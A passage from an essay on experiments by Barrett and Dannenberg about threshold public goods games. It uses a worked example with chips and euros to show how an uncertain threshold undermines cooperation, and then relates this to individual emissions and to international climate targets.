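Semken's subjects were wrong to think that the threshold is known, but a known threshold does help in small groups. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten people contribute to a common account, and everyone lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but groups almost always fell short when they knew only the range in which it lay. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm. In a 2014 follow-up, they varied the width of the range and found that cooperation held when the range was narrow but collapsed beyond a certain width.

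A simplified version of the game shows why. Ten players must contribute 150 chips between them or lose €15 each, and each chip costs €1. If the others have contributed 149, the last chip costs a player €1 and saves her €15. If the threshold is instead unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by about one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to her, so a player who counts only her own money keeps the chip. But the chip is worth €1.50 to the ten players together, so a player who counts everyone's money equally still contributes it.

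Hiding the threshold has the opposite effect for the woman with the car, because her tonne carries a tiny share of the risk only while nobody knows where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had their own money at stake in a group small enough for one person to tip the result, so their failures are weak evidence about whether she should cycle. They are more relevant to governments, which are few enough for one large emitter to matter and have tried to agree on a limit such as 2°C without knowing where the danger starts.
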